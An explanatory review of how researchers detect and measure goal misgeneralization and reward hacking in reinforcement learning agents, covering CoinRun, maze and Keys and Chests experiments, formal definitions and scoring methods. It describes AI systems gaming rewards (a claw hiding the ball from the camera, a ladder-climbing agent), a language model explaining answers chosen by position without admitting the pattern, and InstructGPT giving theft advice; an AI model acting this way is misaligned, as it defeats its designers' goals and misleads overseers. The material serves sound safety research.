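# Detecting and measuring proxy-objective failures in reinforcement learning agents

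## Why a low score does not show what went wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. Its designers choose the rewards so that an agent that earns many of them will be doing what they want. When a trained agent later scores badly in new surroundings, the designers cannot tell why from the score alone. The agent may be unable to cope there, or it may be skillfully pursuing a different goal that happened to earn the same rewards during training.

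CoinRun, a simple platform game, is the usual example. The agent starts at the left of the screen, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin always at the far right, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents mostly ran past the coin to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles, and so scored zero. An agent that mistimed its jumps and fell into a pit before reaching the coin would also score zero, because CoinRun rewards nothing else. That agent would need to learn to time its jumps, whereas the agent that runs to the far wall already jumps well, and more practice on the original levels would only make it reach the wall faster.

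### The basic vocabulary

A *state* is a description of the environment at one moment: where the agent stands, where the enemies are, where the coin is. An *action* is something the agent can do there, such as jumping or moving right. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the agent has observed so far into its next action, or into probabilities over several actions, and training an agent means adjusting its policy. A *reward function* attaches a number to what happens. The *return* is the total of those numbers over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Many authors multiply later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, write the return of an endless sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on as

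$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward function.

Researchers can score a recorded episode under any number of reward functions, and much of the work on diagnosing failures depends on doing so. The *intended goal* is what the designers want, written as a reward function where possible. The *training reward* is the signal they train the agent on, which may or may not express the intended goal correctly. A *proxy goal* is a different reward function that favours much the same behaviour as the intended goal in most training situations but not in all situations. For example, "get to the end of the level" is a proxy for "get the coin". An episode's *true return* is its score under the intended goal, and its *proxy return* is its score under the proxy goal.

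A *level* is one configuration of an environment, such as one maze layout. Langosco and colleagues trained their agents on 100,000 levels that a program had generated. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the mix of situations an agent met in training and the mix it meets afterwards. Moving the coin can produce this shift. So can letting an agent run for longer than it ever ran in training, because it can then reach states that never occurred in the shorter training episodes.

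Agents also differ in where their experience comes from. In *online* reinforcement learning, the agent acts in the environment, and the training algorithm updates the policy from the results. The updated policy then acts differently and so produces different data. Langosco and colleagues trained their CoinRun agents this way.

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes, without trying actions itself. If no recording covers a situation, training cannot correct what the agent would do there. Some offline methods, such as the Decision Transformer, treat the recordings as sequences and learn to predict the next action.

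### One symptom, several failures

An agent may have a low true return because of a *capability failure*, where it cannot act effectively towards any relevant goal in the situation. It may instead show *goal misgeneralization*, where the training reward was correct but the agent competently pursues a proxy goal in new situations. Or it may be *reward hacking*, scoring well on a flawed training reward while failing the intended goal. The last two are proxy-objective failures, because a competent agent pursues a proxy at the expense of the intended goal.

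| Failure | Was the training reward correct? | Training reward earned at test time | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability failure | Makes no difference | Low | Low | Low |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | Low | Low | High |
| Reward hacking | No | High | Low | High |

The true-return column has the same entry in every row, so the score designers care about most cannot be used to tell the failures apart. The training reward can be used to identify reward hacking. Langosco and colleagues explain in a footnote that misspecified rewards lead to unintended behaviour that scores highly on the reward function, while a model with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on the reward it was trained on. These two failures are easy to confuse because both end with a capable agent doing the wrong thing.

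Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, retell a well-known case of reward hacking. Human supervisors, watching through a camera, rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The policy learned to place the claw between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp, so it kept earning its training reward without grabbing the ball.

Separating capability failure from goal misgeneralization requires the proxy return, which is harder to get because someone must first guess the proxy. It also requires levels where pursuing the proxy goal can produce different returns from pursuing the intended goal. If the coin is at the end of the level, an agent that seeks the coin and an agent that seeks the end earn the same intended return and the same proxy return. The table applies to *distinguishing levels*, in which some policy that is optimal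 for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal.

Even in a level that separates the intended goal from the proxy, an agent's behaviour sometimes doesn't show which failure occurred. If the CoinRun designers had mistakenly rewarded the agent for touching the far wall, it would run past the coin just as the agents of Langosco and colleagues did, but the failure would be reward hacking rather than goal misgeneralization. We could tell the two apart only by checking the reward function.

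It is also unclear what counts as a low score. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition requires low reward at test time but sets no threshold. Reinforcement learning researchers often measure *regret*, the best return achievable in a level minus the return the agent achieves there. Marklund and colleagues object that a result below the best possible may still be good, so regret cannot distinguish a mediocre outcome from a harmful one. They propose comparing the agent's result with what would have happened had nobody deployed it. By that comparison, neither CoinRun agent did any harm, because a level with no agent in it also yields zero.

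### What counts as pursuing the wrong goal

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define goal misgeneralization by three conditions in the test setting: the model has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, its behaviour is not consistent with that goal, and its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Here, a model is "capable" of a task in some setting if someone can tune it to do the task well there more quickly than they could teach it from scratch. Its behaviour is "consistent" with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour, without any tuning, as doing the task well. The model need not represent the goal or have anything like a desire for it.

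The smallest example has no neural network. An assistant books flights for a user called Alice by scoring each flight on its price, its number of stops and whether it flies at night. Alice dislikes all three, with weights of −1 on price, −5 on stops and −3 on night. In one training case, she picks a non-stop night flight priced at 7 over a one-stop night flight at 4 and a one-stop daytime flight at 8. Her weights give these flights −10, −12 and −13, so the chosen flight scores highest. But it also scores highest with weights of 1, −5 and 2, which give the flights 9, 1 and 3. Both sets of weights fit the other training case as well.

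An assistant that happens to learn the weights 1, −5 and 2 therefore gets all its training right while scoring flights as though Alice liked expensive night flights, and in the test case it books the worst flight on the list. It meets every part of the definition, including capability, since anyone can repair it by typing in Alice's weights. It would have been a capability failure if Alice had instead wanted as few daytime flights as possible, because the assistant has no feature that counts them and so no weights would have helped.

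The main difference between the two definitions is that Shah and colleagues require the agent to be capable of achieving the intended goal, while Langosco and colleagues require only that the policy act in a goal-directed way and earn little reward. If an agent pursues a nearby proxy because it can't achieve the intended goal, the looser definition could count this as goal misgeneralization, whereas Shah and colleagues would call it a capability failure. Their definition also applies to any learning system, including models that learn from recordings and never collect a reward themselves.

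One could argue that the CoinRun agent lacks the skill of steering towards coins, in which case its failure looks like incompetence too. The tuning test at least allows an experiment to address this dispute, but its weak point is the word "quickly", because how much tuning is too much remains a judgement. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional.

Even with a definition, real systems can be hard to classify. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, which still gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Perhaps training had mostly covered innocent questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the feedback as well as the intended goal did. If so, the failure was goal misgeneralization. But the people who rated answers were told to put helpfulness first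 and may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the training reward itself was wrong. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy. Shah and colleagues left the case undecided, which seems right, because the answer depends on what the raters did, and studying the model's replies would not show that.

### Earlier names, and the separate matter of inner optimizers

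Langosco and colleagues trace the distinction, which predates its current name, to 2019, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues published *Risks from Learned Optimization* and one of the report's contributors wrote a short companion note, *2-D Robustness*. In it, Mikulik (2019) proposed that robustness to new situations has two axes, roughly capability and alignment, where most people had treated it as a single quantity. Capabilities that carry over to a new situation are desirable only if the goal carries over too. Mikulik conceded that there was no obvious way to measure either axis.

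In the discussion under *2-D Robustness*, one commenter said there may be no fully principled way to separate an imperfect agent's abilities from its preferences. If a robot's planner gets stuck on a hard problem, the robot has failed at its goal, but an observer who assumes that it plans perfectly can always find some strange reward function that its behaviour maximizes. The commenter still thought the distinction useful because people can often guess from experiments which kind of failure occurred.

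The first experiments on goal misgeneralization appeared in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where Langosco di Langosco and Sharkey used the term "objective robustness failure" for agents that keep their capabilities in new surroundings but pursue the wrong objective. The later paper switched to Rohin Shah's term, "goal misgeneralization", partly to avoid confusion with misspecified rewards. Reward hacking also has other names. Shah and colleagues call it "specification gaming", and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* pairs "goal misgeneralisation" with "goal misspecification". Many writers use "outer misalignment" for a gap between what the designers want and the reward they wrote, and "inner misalignment" for a gap between that reward and what the agent ends up pursuing.

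Some people reserve "inner" for a narrower idea. Hubinger and colleagues were concerned with *mesa-optimization*, in which a trained model itself runs an optimization process, such as a search over plans, towards its own objective. An agent can misgeneralize without doing this. A network that had learned only reflexes for moving right past obstacles would fail the CoinRun test just as a planner with the wrong goal would. Conversely, Langosco and colleagues point out that a model could contain an internal optimizer with the correct objective and still achieve it by undesirable means, as when a prediction system makes its own predictions come true. They state that their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimization. A behavioural test can find a misgeneralized goal without showing whether the agent contains an optimizer, which depends on the agent's internal workings.

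### Why the remedy depends on the diagnosis

Ngo and colleagues consider an agent that plans using a transition model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model, which estimates the reward each predicted state will bring. The agent generates many candidate sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and picks the one with the highest estimated reward. A better transition model should make such an agent fail less often through incompetence. But if the reward model is systematically biased, better predictions let the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal, and goal misgeneralization can get worse. This is an argument, not an experiment, and it applies most clearly to agents whose knowledge and goals are in separate parts. The CoinRun agents had no such parts, but a weaker form of the conclusion still applies to them, because a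 CoinRun agent that was better at jumping would miss the coin more reliably.

Ngo and colleagues argue that reward hacking also gets worse because correct rewards become harder to write as agents produce more complex outputs and get better at exploiting mistakes. A commenter on Mikulik's note concluded more generally that, as models grow, capability failures may fade and alignment failures worsen.

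Giving a weak agent more training of the same kind or a larger network, the usual remedies, is a mistake when the cause of the failure is unknown. Goal misgeneralization calls for different training situations. In those cases, the reward was correct but consistent with several goals, and the agent had too little experience of levels where those goals lead to different behaviour. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that finds such levels and presents them more often, which was enough to produce the intended behaviour in most of its tests. Shah and colleagues also recommend more varied training, but note that designers must somehow anticipate which kinds of variety will matter.

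If the reward function is flawed and rewards touching the wall, training the agent with a thousand new coin positions will only reinforce that behavior. The designers have to correct the reward, and Shah and colleagues advise doing that before worrying about misgeneralization.

The failures also differ in how much damage they can do. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that must visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, gaining reward for each correct visit and losing it for each wrong one. During training, a partner bot often showed it the correct order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped in a partner that always visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe that reward. Doing nothing or moving at random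 would usually have earned 0 or 1, so the agent's skill at following its partner made the result much worse.

It is less clear how often agents fail in this coherent way, though it seems to be common in small mazes. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek particular coloured shapes, then placed them in mazes with pairs of objects they had not met together. Training had never constrained how they chose between these objects, yet in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for checking, a single score per object predicted which one an agent would reach more often.

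Language models' errors look less consistent. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) gave models the same tasks many times and split their errors into bias, which repeats across attempts, and variance, which does not. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance. On the hardest questions, larger models tended to make fewer errors but less consistent ones. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are less likely to fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. Their measure does not quite match the classification in the table, though, because the upside-down agent repeatedly gets stuck in the same place, which is a consistent error with no goal behind it. Hägele and colleagues also believe that their tasks involved no serious misspecification of the reward. They worry that a flawed reward would come to account for most of the error as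 models improve, because greater capability reduces the other sources of error.

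## Test environments that separate the proxy from the intended goal

To find out whether an agent has learned the proxy or the intended goal, an experimenter first trains it in levels where pursuing either one earns the same reward. Everything else about these levels should vary, so that the agent learns skills that still work when the levels change. The experimenter then tests the agent in levels where the two goals call for different behavior and records which goal it pursues.

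*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. The level generator always put the coin at the far right, which unintentionally made reaching the far right a proxy for getting the coin. An agent that had learned only to go there could get a perfect score on a test of generalization.

Langosco and colleagues separated the proxy from the intended goal in CoinRun and three other tests, all adapted from Procgen, a suite of simple arcade games with procedurally generated levels. Their agents saw only screen pixels and learned through proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used online algorithm.

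| Test | In training | At test time | Suspected proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Coin at the right-hand end | Coin anywhere the agent can reach | Move right |
| Maze I | Cheese in the upper right corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the upper right corner |
| Maze II | A yellow diagonal line, anywhere | A yellow gem and a red diagonal line, anywhere | Go to the yellow object |
| Keys and Chests | Twice as many chests as keys | Twice as many keys as chests | Collect keys |

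### Two preconditions

Langosco and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization requires a training environment diverse enough for the agent to learn robust capabilities, and a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but diverges from it at test time.

Agents trained without diverse levels tend to memorize a sequence of actions that stops working as soon as anything moves, which is a capability failure. The environment also needs a proxy because the agent earns high reward in training, so whatever it pursues must correlate with the intended goal there.

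The two conditions together don't guarantee the failure. An agent that has only found coins at the end of the level could still learn to seek coins, since both goals fit its experience equally well. Which goal it learns depends on the *inductive biases* of the network and the training algorithm, meaning their tendency to settle on some solutions over others that fit the data just as well. Langosco and colleagues add that the conditions are easy to meet, because almost every real task needs varied training and complex environments are full of proxies.

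Training environments must be varied enough for the agent to learn skills that survive a change, a condition that is easy to overlook. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) includes a case study on goal misgeneralization in which the goal is always in the top right corner during training and the lava around it never moves. The policy is a decision tree, a set of if-then rules that a person can read, and its rules solved that exact layout without any general method for reaching the goal. The example shows the value of readable policies, but it is a less convincing case of goal misgeneralization because an agent trained on only one layout has had little chance to learn such skills. If it fails when the goal and the lava move, it may be incompetent rather than pursuing the wrong goal.

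### CoinRun, a proxy of direction

The CoinRun agents that ran past the coin had trained only on levels with the coin at the end. Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in different fractions of the training levels. Randomizing its position in 2 per cent of levels, or about 2,000 in 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin at test time, and more randomization helped further. Randomizing 2 per cent of levels had this effect even though a policy that ran to the end of every level and missed every displaced coin would have lost at most 2 per cent of its training reward.

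The researchers counted capability failures separately from goal misgeneralization. A capability failure was an episode in which the agent died or got stuck, reaching neither the coin nor the end of the level. They measured these failures on the training levels, where the coin is usually at the end. They measured goal misgeneralization on levels with randomly placed coins, counting episodes in which the agent missed the coin but still reached the end. A single failure rate could have hidden a trade-off if randomly placed coins in training had made the agents better at seeking coins but worse at staying alive. The goal misgeneralization count also includes only episodes in which the agent was skilled enough to get past the obstacles, since it can't reach the end otherwise. But capability failures were counted only on familiar levels, so the count doesn't measure how often an agent dies when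 the coin is somewhere unusual.

Counting coins can also mislead, because an agent that simply runs to the right will hit some of them by accident, and its score can suggest that it has half learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the usual way and found that it got the coin in 59.13 per cent of 50,000 test levels. A program that chose at random between moving right and jumping right got it in 55.50 per cent. They thought the 3.63-point difference plausibly came from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also watched the agent jump endlessly against the far wall with the coin in view behind it.

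The crude program differs from the trained agent in skill as well as in goal, so a better baseline is an agent that plays equally well but cannot see the coin. Langosco and colleagues therefore computed how often such an agent would still collect the coin. Even their agents trained without randomized coin positions misgeneralized less often than expected from this baseline, so they may have had a slight tendency to move toward the coin.

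Shah and colleagues found no sign of such a pull. They repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and ten random seeds, which set the chance elements of a training run. Their agents earned almost the same reward whether or not the coin was visible, which suggests that they hit coins only by accident. Shah and colleagues found another simple remedy. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level went on to collect coins anywhere in the level.

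### Maze I, a proxy of location

In Maze I, the agent is a mouse that earns its reward by reaching a piece of cheese. After training with the cheese always in the upper right corner, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Langosco and colleagues then widened the region where the cheese could appear in training, from a single square up to a size of 16. As the region grew, the agents got better at finding cheese in fully random mazes, but they kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

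The layout of the levels may partly explain why a little variety fixed the CoinRun agents but not the maze agents. A CoinRun agent starts at the far left, so every coin lies to its right, and a policy of running right and grabbing any coin that comes into view will work almost anywhere. A mouse that heads for the upper right of the maze and only then looks for cheese also does well in training, even when the region where the cheese appears is fairly wide. But in a random maze, it will go straight past cheese that lies down another branch.

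Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked more closely at these agents, mainly one trained with the cheese in the top right 5 × 5 squares. They discarded many mazes, because cheese that lies on the way to the corner doesn't show which goal the agent is pursuing. They kept only mazes that had the cheese outside the 5 × 5 region and a *decision square*, where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 runs. The agents trained with the cheese in a 1 × 1 or 2 × 2 region never pursued cheese outside the 5 × 5 corner.

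The 5 × 5 agent was more likely to go for cheese that was close, so it would be wrong to describe it as simply seeking the corner. Mini and colleagues could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy from three distances: from the cheese to the top right square, from the decision square to the cheese in steps, and from the decision square to the cheese in a straight line. Straight-line distance seemed to matter even after they allowed for the number of steps, although only steps should matter to a mouse that cannot walk through walls. They conclude that the agent pursues different goals in different contexts, and that seeing cheese nearby activates one of them. A designer who tested the agent in only a few mazes could easily have concluded either that it sought the cheese or that it sought the corner.

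A location proxy can also be tested without a maze. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a language model trains on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer is always A, and it learns to choose answers by position. This is goal misgeneralization rather than reward hacking, the term used in the title, because the reward is correct for every training question. The paper cites a 2023 experiment that produced a similar effect without training. When the worked examples in a prompt all had A as the answer, models gave reasons for choosing A without mentioning the pattern, and their accuracy fell by up to 36 per cent.

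### Maze II, an ambiguous appearance

In Maze II, the yellow line can appear anywhere in the maze during training, so the agent can't find it by learning a fixed location. At test time, the agent has to choose between a yellow gem, which matches the line's colour, and a red line, which matches its shape. Langosco and colleagues' agent chose the gem 89 per cent of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where the red line blocked the way to the gem. The training reward doesn't cover either object, so this choice counts as goal misgeneralization only if the designer wanted the agent to seek lines.

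The 89 per cent figure is also weaker evidence of a preference than it looks, because the agent often sees only one of the two objects. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the program shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent receives it, which leaves only a few pixels for each object in large mazes. In a sample of 100 levels, the line vanished about half the time and the gem about 20 per cent of the time.

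Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simpler version, with 5 × 5 mazes, no dead ends and pure-coloured objects that stay visible, and trained over 1,000 agents in it. They measured skill by episode length, which was about 4 steps for a trained agent and 96 for a random one. As in CoinRun, they also checked how often agents reached an object by accident. An agent on its way to a yellow line stepped on an invisible object about 20 per cent of the time, so they treated reaching an object first in 80 per cent of levels as a full preference for it.

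Most of their first 100 agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but many of the same agents chose the line when the researchers made it green. They propose that this happens because computers store images in separate red, green and blue channels. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either of those channels, and nothing in training favours one over the other. An agent that relies on the red channel is not attracted to a green line and goes to the gem, while one that relies on the green channel can still pick out the line.

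To check this, they gave agents a choice between a red line and a green line on a black background. The agents split roughly evenly, and their preference explained a little over half of the variation in how they chose between the red line and the yellow gem (R² = 0.56). These agents differed only in their random seed, so repeating the same training could produce a different goal. However, Ramanauskas and Şimşek could not explain why agents trained on a red line, which had only one channel to learn from, split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem.

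In more recent work by Brown and Young, maze agents tended to favour new objects with the shape of their training goal over those with its colour, the reverse of the earlier result. The two studies used different networks, mazes and objects, and Brown and Young used only one seed per agent, so I would not infer a general rule from either result. Their more useful finding is that when agents trained on one object and then on another, features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object did not share them. A test that considers only the latest stage of training could therefore miss a proxy that the agent learned earlier.

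### Keys and Chests, a useful intermediate step

In Keys and Chests, the agent collects keys in a maze and earns reward only by using them to open chests, one key per chest. Keys are scarce in training, so every key is worth collecting, but at test time half of them are useless. The agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally an agent left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

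This is a milder failure than running past a coin. An agent that collects every key and then opens every chest still gets the full reward, but later than it could have. Langosco and colleagues trained with a discount factor of 0.999, so a chest opened 100 steps late keeps about 90 per cent of its value. Agents that tried to collect the keys already in their inventory lost more reward. Collecting keys was also an imperfect proxy from the start, because an agent that never visited a chest would earn nothing. Langosco and colleagues therefore describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests.

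Shah and colleagues produced a similar failure just by letting the agent run for longer. In their Monster Gridworld, the agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. A shield earns nothing, but when a monster hits an agent that carries one, both the monster and the shield disappear. In training episodes of 25 steps, monsters were almost always present, so focusing on shields was a good strategy. Over 200 steps, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, creating a situation they had rarely met in training, yet they kept favoring shields over apples. Agents trained on 100-step episodes had experienced periods without monsters, and they switched to apples.

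The grid worlds in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* include later versions of the maze and Keys and Chests tests.

### Why the proxy is often easier to learn

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler or denser than the intended goal. A proxy is simpler when it relies on features the network picks up more readily. For example, a CoinRun agent can move right without finding the coin on the screen.

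A proxy is denser when the agent has more frequent opportunities to achieve it. Density matters because the reward in Keys and Chests may arrive long after the agent picks up the key that made it possible. Alongside the policy, PPO trains a critic that predicts how much reward is still to come. Once the critic has learned that keys lead to open chests, picking up a key raises its prediction, so training can reinforce the actions that led to the key before the agent opens a chest. This works while keys are scarce, but when they become plentiful, the agent keeps collecting them even though extra keys no longer help it open chests.

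A flawed reward can also make an agent confuse a step with the goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained to play Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must climb a ladder to get a key. The reward function was learned, and it tended to give reward when real reward was only expected. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. This is reward hacking, unlike the failure in Keys and Chests, where the agents never received any reward for a key.

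Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 observation by Singh and colleagues that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when their designers train them on a proxy. Langosco and colleagues also compare their agents to humans, who evolved under selection for reproductive success but mostly care about things like food and love.

### Guessing the proxy in advance

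All of these tests depend on researchers guessing which proxy the agent might have learned. In CoinRun, they moved the coin because they thought the agent might be learning to go right. If they had changed only the coin's colour, the agent would have kept collecting it and passed. Identifying what the agent has learned also depends on guesswork. Langosco and colleagues point out that their CoinRun results also fit an agent that seeks a tall, left-facing wall. The evidence favoured "move right" only after a further test in which the agent could pass through the end wall.

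A designer's guess about the proxy can also be nearly right and still mislead. Maze II tests colour against shape, which are natural categories for a person, but agents in the simplified version had often learned to rely on a single colour channel. An experimenter who tested them only with a red line would have concluded that they prefer colour. Shah and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Few designers would have thought to test for that. Varied training has the same problem, because many features of the world stay fixed throughout it.

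Testing many combinations reduces the reliance on guesses. Brown and Young ran each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, then built a model that predicts an agent's choices from its training history. The model gives each colour and shape a weight, and an object's value depends on the weights of its features. Training on an object raises the weights of its features, with more noticeable features rising faster, so other objects with those features gain value too. If an earlier stage has already made one of the features valuable, there is less left to learn and the new features gain little. With 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, the model predicted their choices well. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also worked for agents with two. But the experimenters still chose which features to include, so the model cannot represent a preference for anything other than colours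 and shapes, such as the top right corner.

Armstrong and colleagues had an algorithm propose the candidate goals. After normal training, their system collected images from 50 levels with displaced coins, without reward information. It then produced two possible reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin. A person could tell the system which was correct by choosing between two images. After further training on the chosen reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70 per cent of test levels. This method removes the need to guess the proxy, but it requires images from the altered levels, so someone must either foresee the change or wait until it happens. The algorithm is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

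Even a well-chosen test provides little evidence of how common goal misgeneralization is, because its designers picked a situation where they expected to find it. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this about many of their own examples. For a more systematic study, they suggest taking features that stay fixed during training, varying them at test time, and estimating what fraction lead to the failure.

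## Scoring behaviour to separate the wrong goal from lack of skill

Once experimenters suspect a proxy goal and have levels to test for it, they need scores that distinguish an agent that pursues the proxy from one that lacks the skill to reach the intended goal.

### Two kinds of level

Whether a level can reveal the difference depends on what the best policies for each goal do there. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, give this idea a formal definition. Let R be the reward function for the intended goal and R̃ the one for the proxy, and let V^R(π; θ) be the average return of policy π in level θ, scored under R. The level is *non-distinguishing* if

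$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$$

In words, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For a constant C of zero or more, the level is *C-distinguishing* if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde{R}}(\pi;\theta) \not\subseteq \{\pi : V^{R}(\pi;\theta) \geq \max_{\pi'} V^{R}(\pi';\theta) - C\}$$

so that at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than C short of the best possible true return.

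One test environment is a 13 × 13 maze in which a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, which ends the episode. The proxy reward function gives a reward of 1 for the first visit to the top left corner. If the cheese is in that corner, the same shortest route maximises both rewards, so the level is non-distinguishing. If the cheese is instead ten steps from the mouse in a different direction from the corner, going straight to it gives a return of 0.999⁹, or about 0.99, with the discount factor of 0.999 used in the tests. A mouse that takes the shortest route to the corner and stays there gets the maximum proxy return but no reward for the intended goal, so the level is C-distinguishing for every C below 0.99.

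The definition requires only that some of the best policies for the proxy do badly on the true goal. Another policy might visit the corner first and then fetch the cheese with very little loss of return, so an agent can pursue the proxy in a distinguishing level and still score well. The definition also includes levels that are useless for measuring proxy return. If walls seal off the corner, every policy earns zero on the proxy, so all policies are equally good at it, including those that avoid the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though no agent could show there that it was heading for the corner.

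### Four scores

The basic measurement is to run the agent on a batch of each kind of level and calculate its true and proxy returns on each batch. The table gives invented results for four mice, each tested on 100 levels of each kind, with both the cheese and the corner within reach. For simplicity, returns are undiscounted, and each number is the count of levels in which the mouse reached the target.

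| Invented agent | True return, non-distinguishing | Proxy return, non-distinguishing | True return, distinguishing | Proxy return, distinguishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues the corner | 96 | 96 | 12 | 94 |
| Weak everywhere | 14 | 14 | 12 | 11 |
| Loses its skills under the shift | 95 | 95 | 12 | 10 |
| Pursues the cheese | 96 | 96 | 93 | 9 |

Three of the mice have a true return of 12 on distinguishing levels, so their failures look the same by that score alone. The weak mouse also fails when the cheese is in the corner, while the other two do well there. Only the proxy return on distinguishing levels shows that one of those two still navigates competently.

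In this maze, the true and proxy returns always agree on non-distinguishing levels because the cheese is in the corner. In other environments, they can differ on such levels. If an agent earns a high true return but a low proxy return there, it is probably not pursuing that proxy, and the experimenter needs to consider a different one.

The third row of the table, where the mouse reaches neither target, is the hardest to interpret. The mouse may have lost its skills, or it may be competently pursuing something that nobody scored, such as the longest open corridor. Low scores on both goals therefore indicate a capability failure less strongly than a high proxy return indicates a proxy-objective failure.

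Averages can also hide what happened in individual levels. A mouse with a true return of 50 and a proxy return of 50 might reach one target in every level, or both targets in half the levels and neither in the rest. Counting each outcome separately is better. Brown and Young did this in their two-object mazes. They ran 100 episodes for each pair of objects and recorded how often the agent reached the first object, the second object, or neither within 200 steps.

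Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated why some of their agents did badly on distinguishing levels. Most of these agents had rarely or never seen such levels in training. In both cheese environments, every training method produced agents that did well on non-distinguishing levels, so a general lack of skill was not the cause. The researchers then scored the agents' behaviour on 256 distinguishing levels with the proxy reward function and found high proxy returns where true returns were low. Because they had never used the proxy reward in training, this result pointed to goal misgeneralization rather than a flawed reward.

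Their version of Keys and Chests was harder to score because they found no simple reward function for the proxy, so they reported the average number of keys the mouse was carrying. The distinguishing levels had at most three chests, so a mouse carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. Agents trained only on these levels did poorly on the non-distinguishing ones, where keys were scarce. Performance on non-distinguishing levels therefore measures retained skill only for agents that trained on similar levels.

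### What can distort the scores

The generator that Abdel Sadek and colleagues used for the corner maze makes each square a wall with a probability of 25 per cent and does not check that the mouse can reach the cheese. The cheese is unreachable in about 18 per cent of non-distinguishing levels and 7 per cent of distinguishing ones, because non-distinguishing levels put it in the corner, which is easier to wall off than most squares. A perfect agent would therefore reach the cheese more often in distinguishing levels and seem to improve, even though its skill had not changed.

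The proxy return also has a ceiling. On distinguishing levels, the corner can be a wall, and when it is open, other walls probably cut it off about as often as they cut off cheese placed in the corner. If so, even a perfect corner-seeker could reach the corner in only about 60 per cent of levels.

The simplest control is to search each level for paths to both targets and discard levels where either is out of reach. Finding the best possible score can take more work. In Keys and Chests, it meant comparing 21,600 orders in which the mouse could collect items. An easier way to estimate that score is to train agents entirely on levels that distinguish the proxy from the intended goal, although those agents may not be perfect either.

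Accidental success inflates both returns. As with the invisible coin in CoinRun, the control is to work out how often an agent that ignored the target would hit it anyway. Monster Gridworld shows why the proxy return needs this control. Shah and colleagues found that even their well-trained agents kept picking up shields after the monsters were gone, when shields are useless. But they did so at roughly the rate of an agent moving at random, so there was no reason to think they were seeking shields. Without that comparison, the pickups could have looked like a remnant of the wrong goal.

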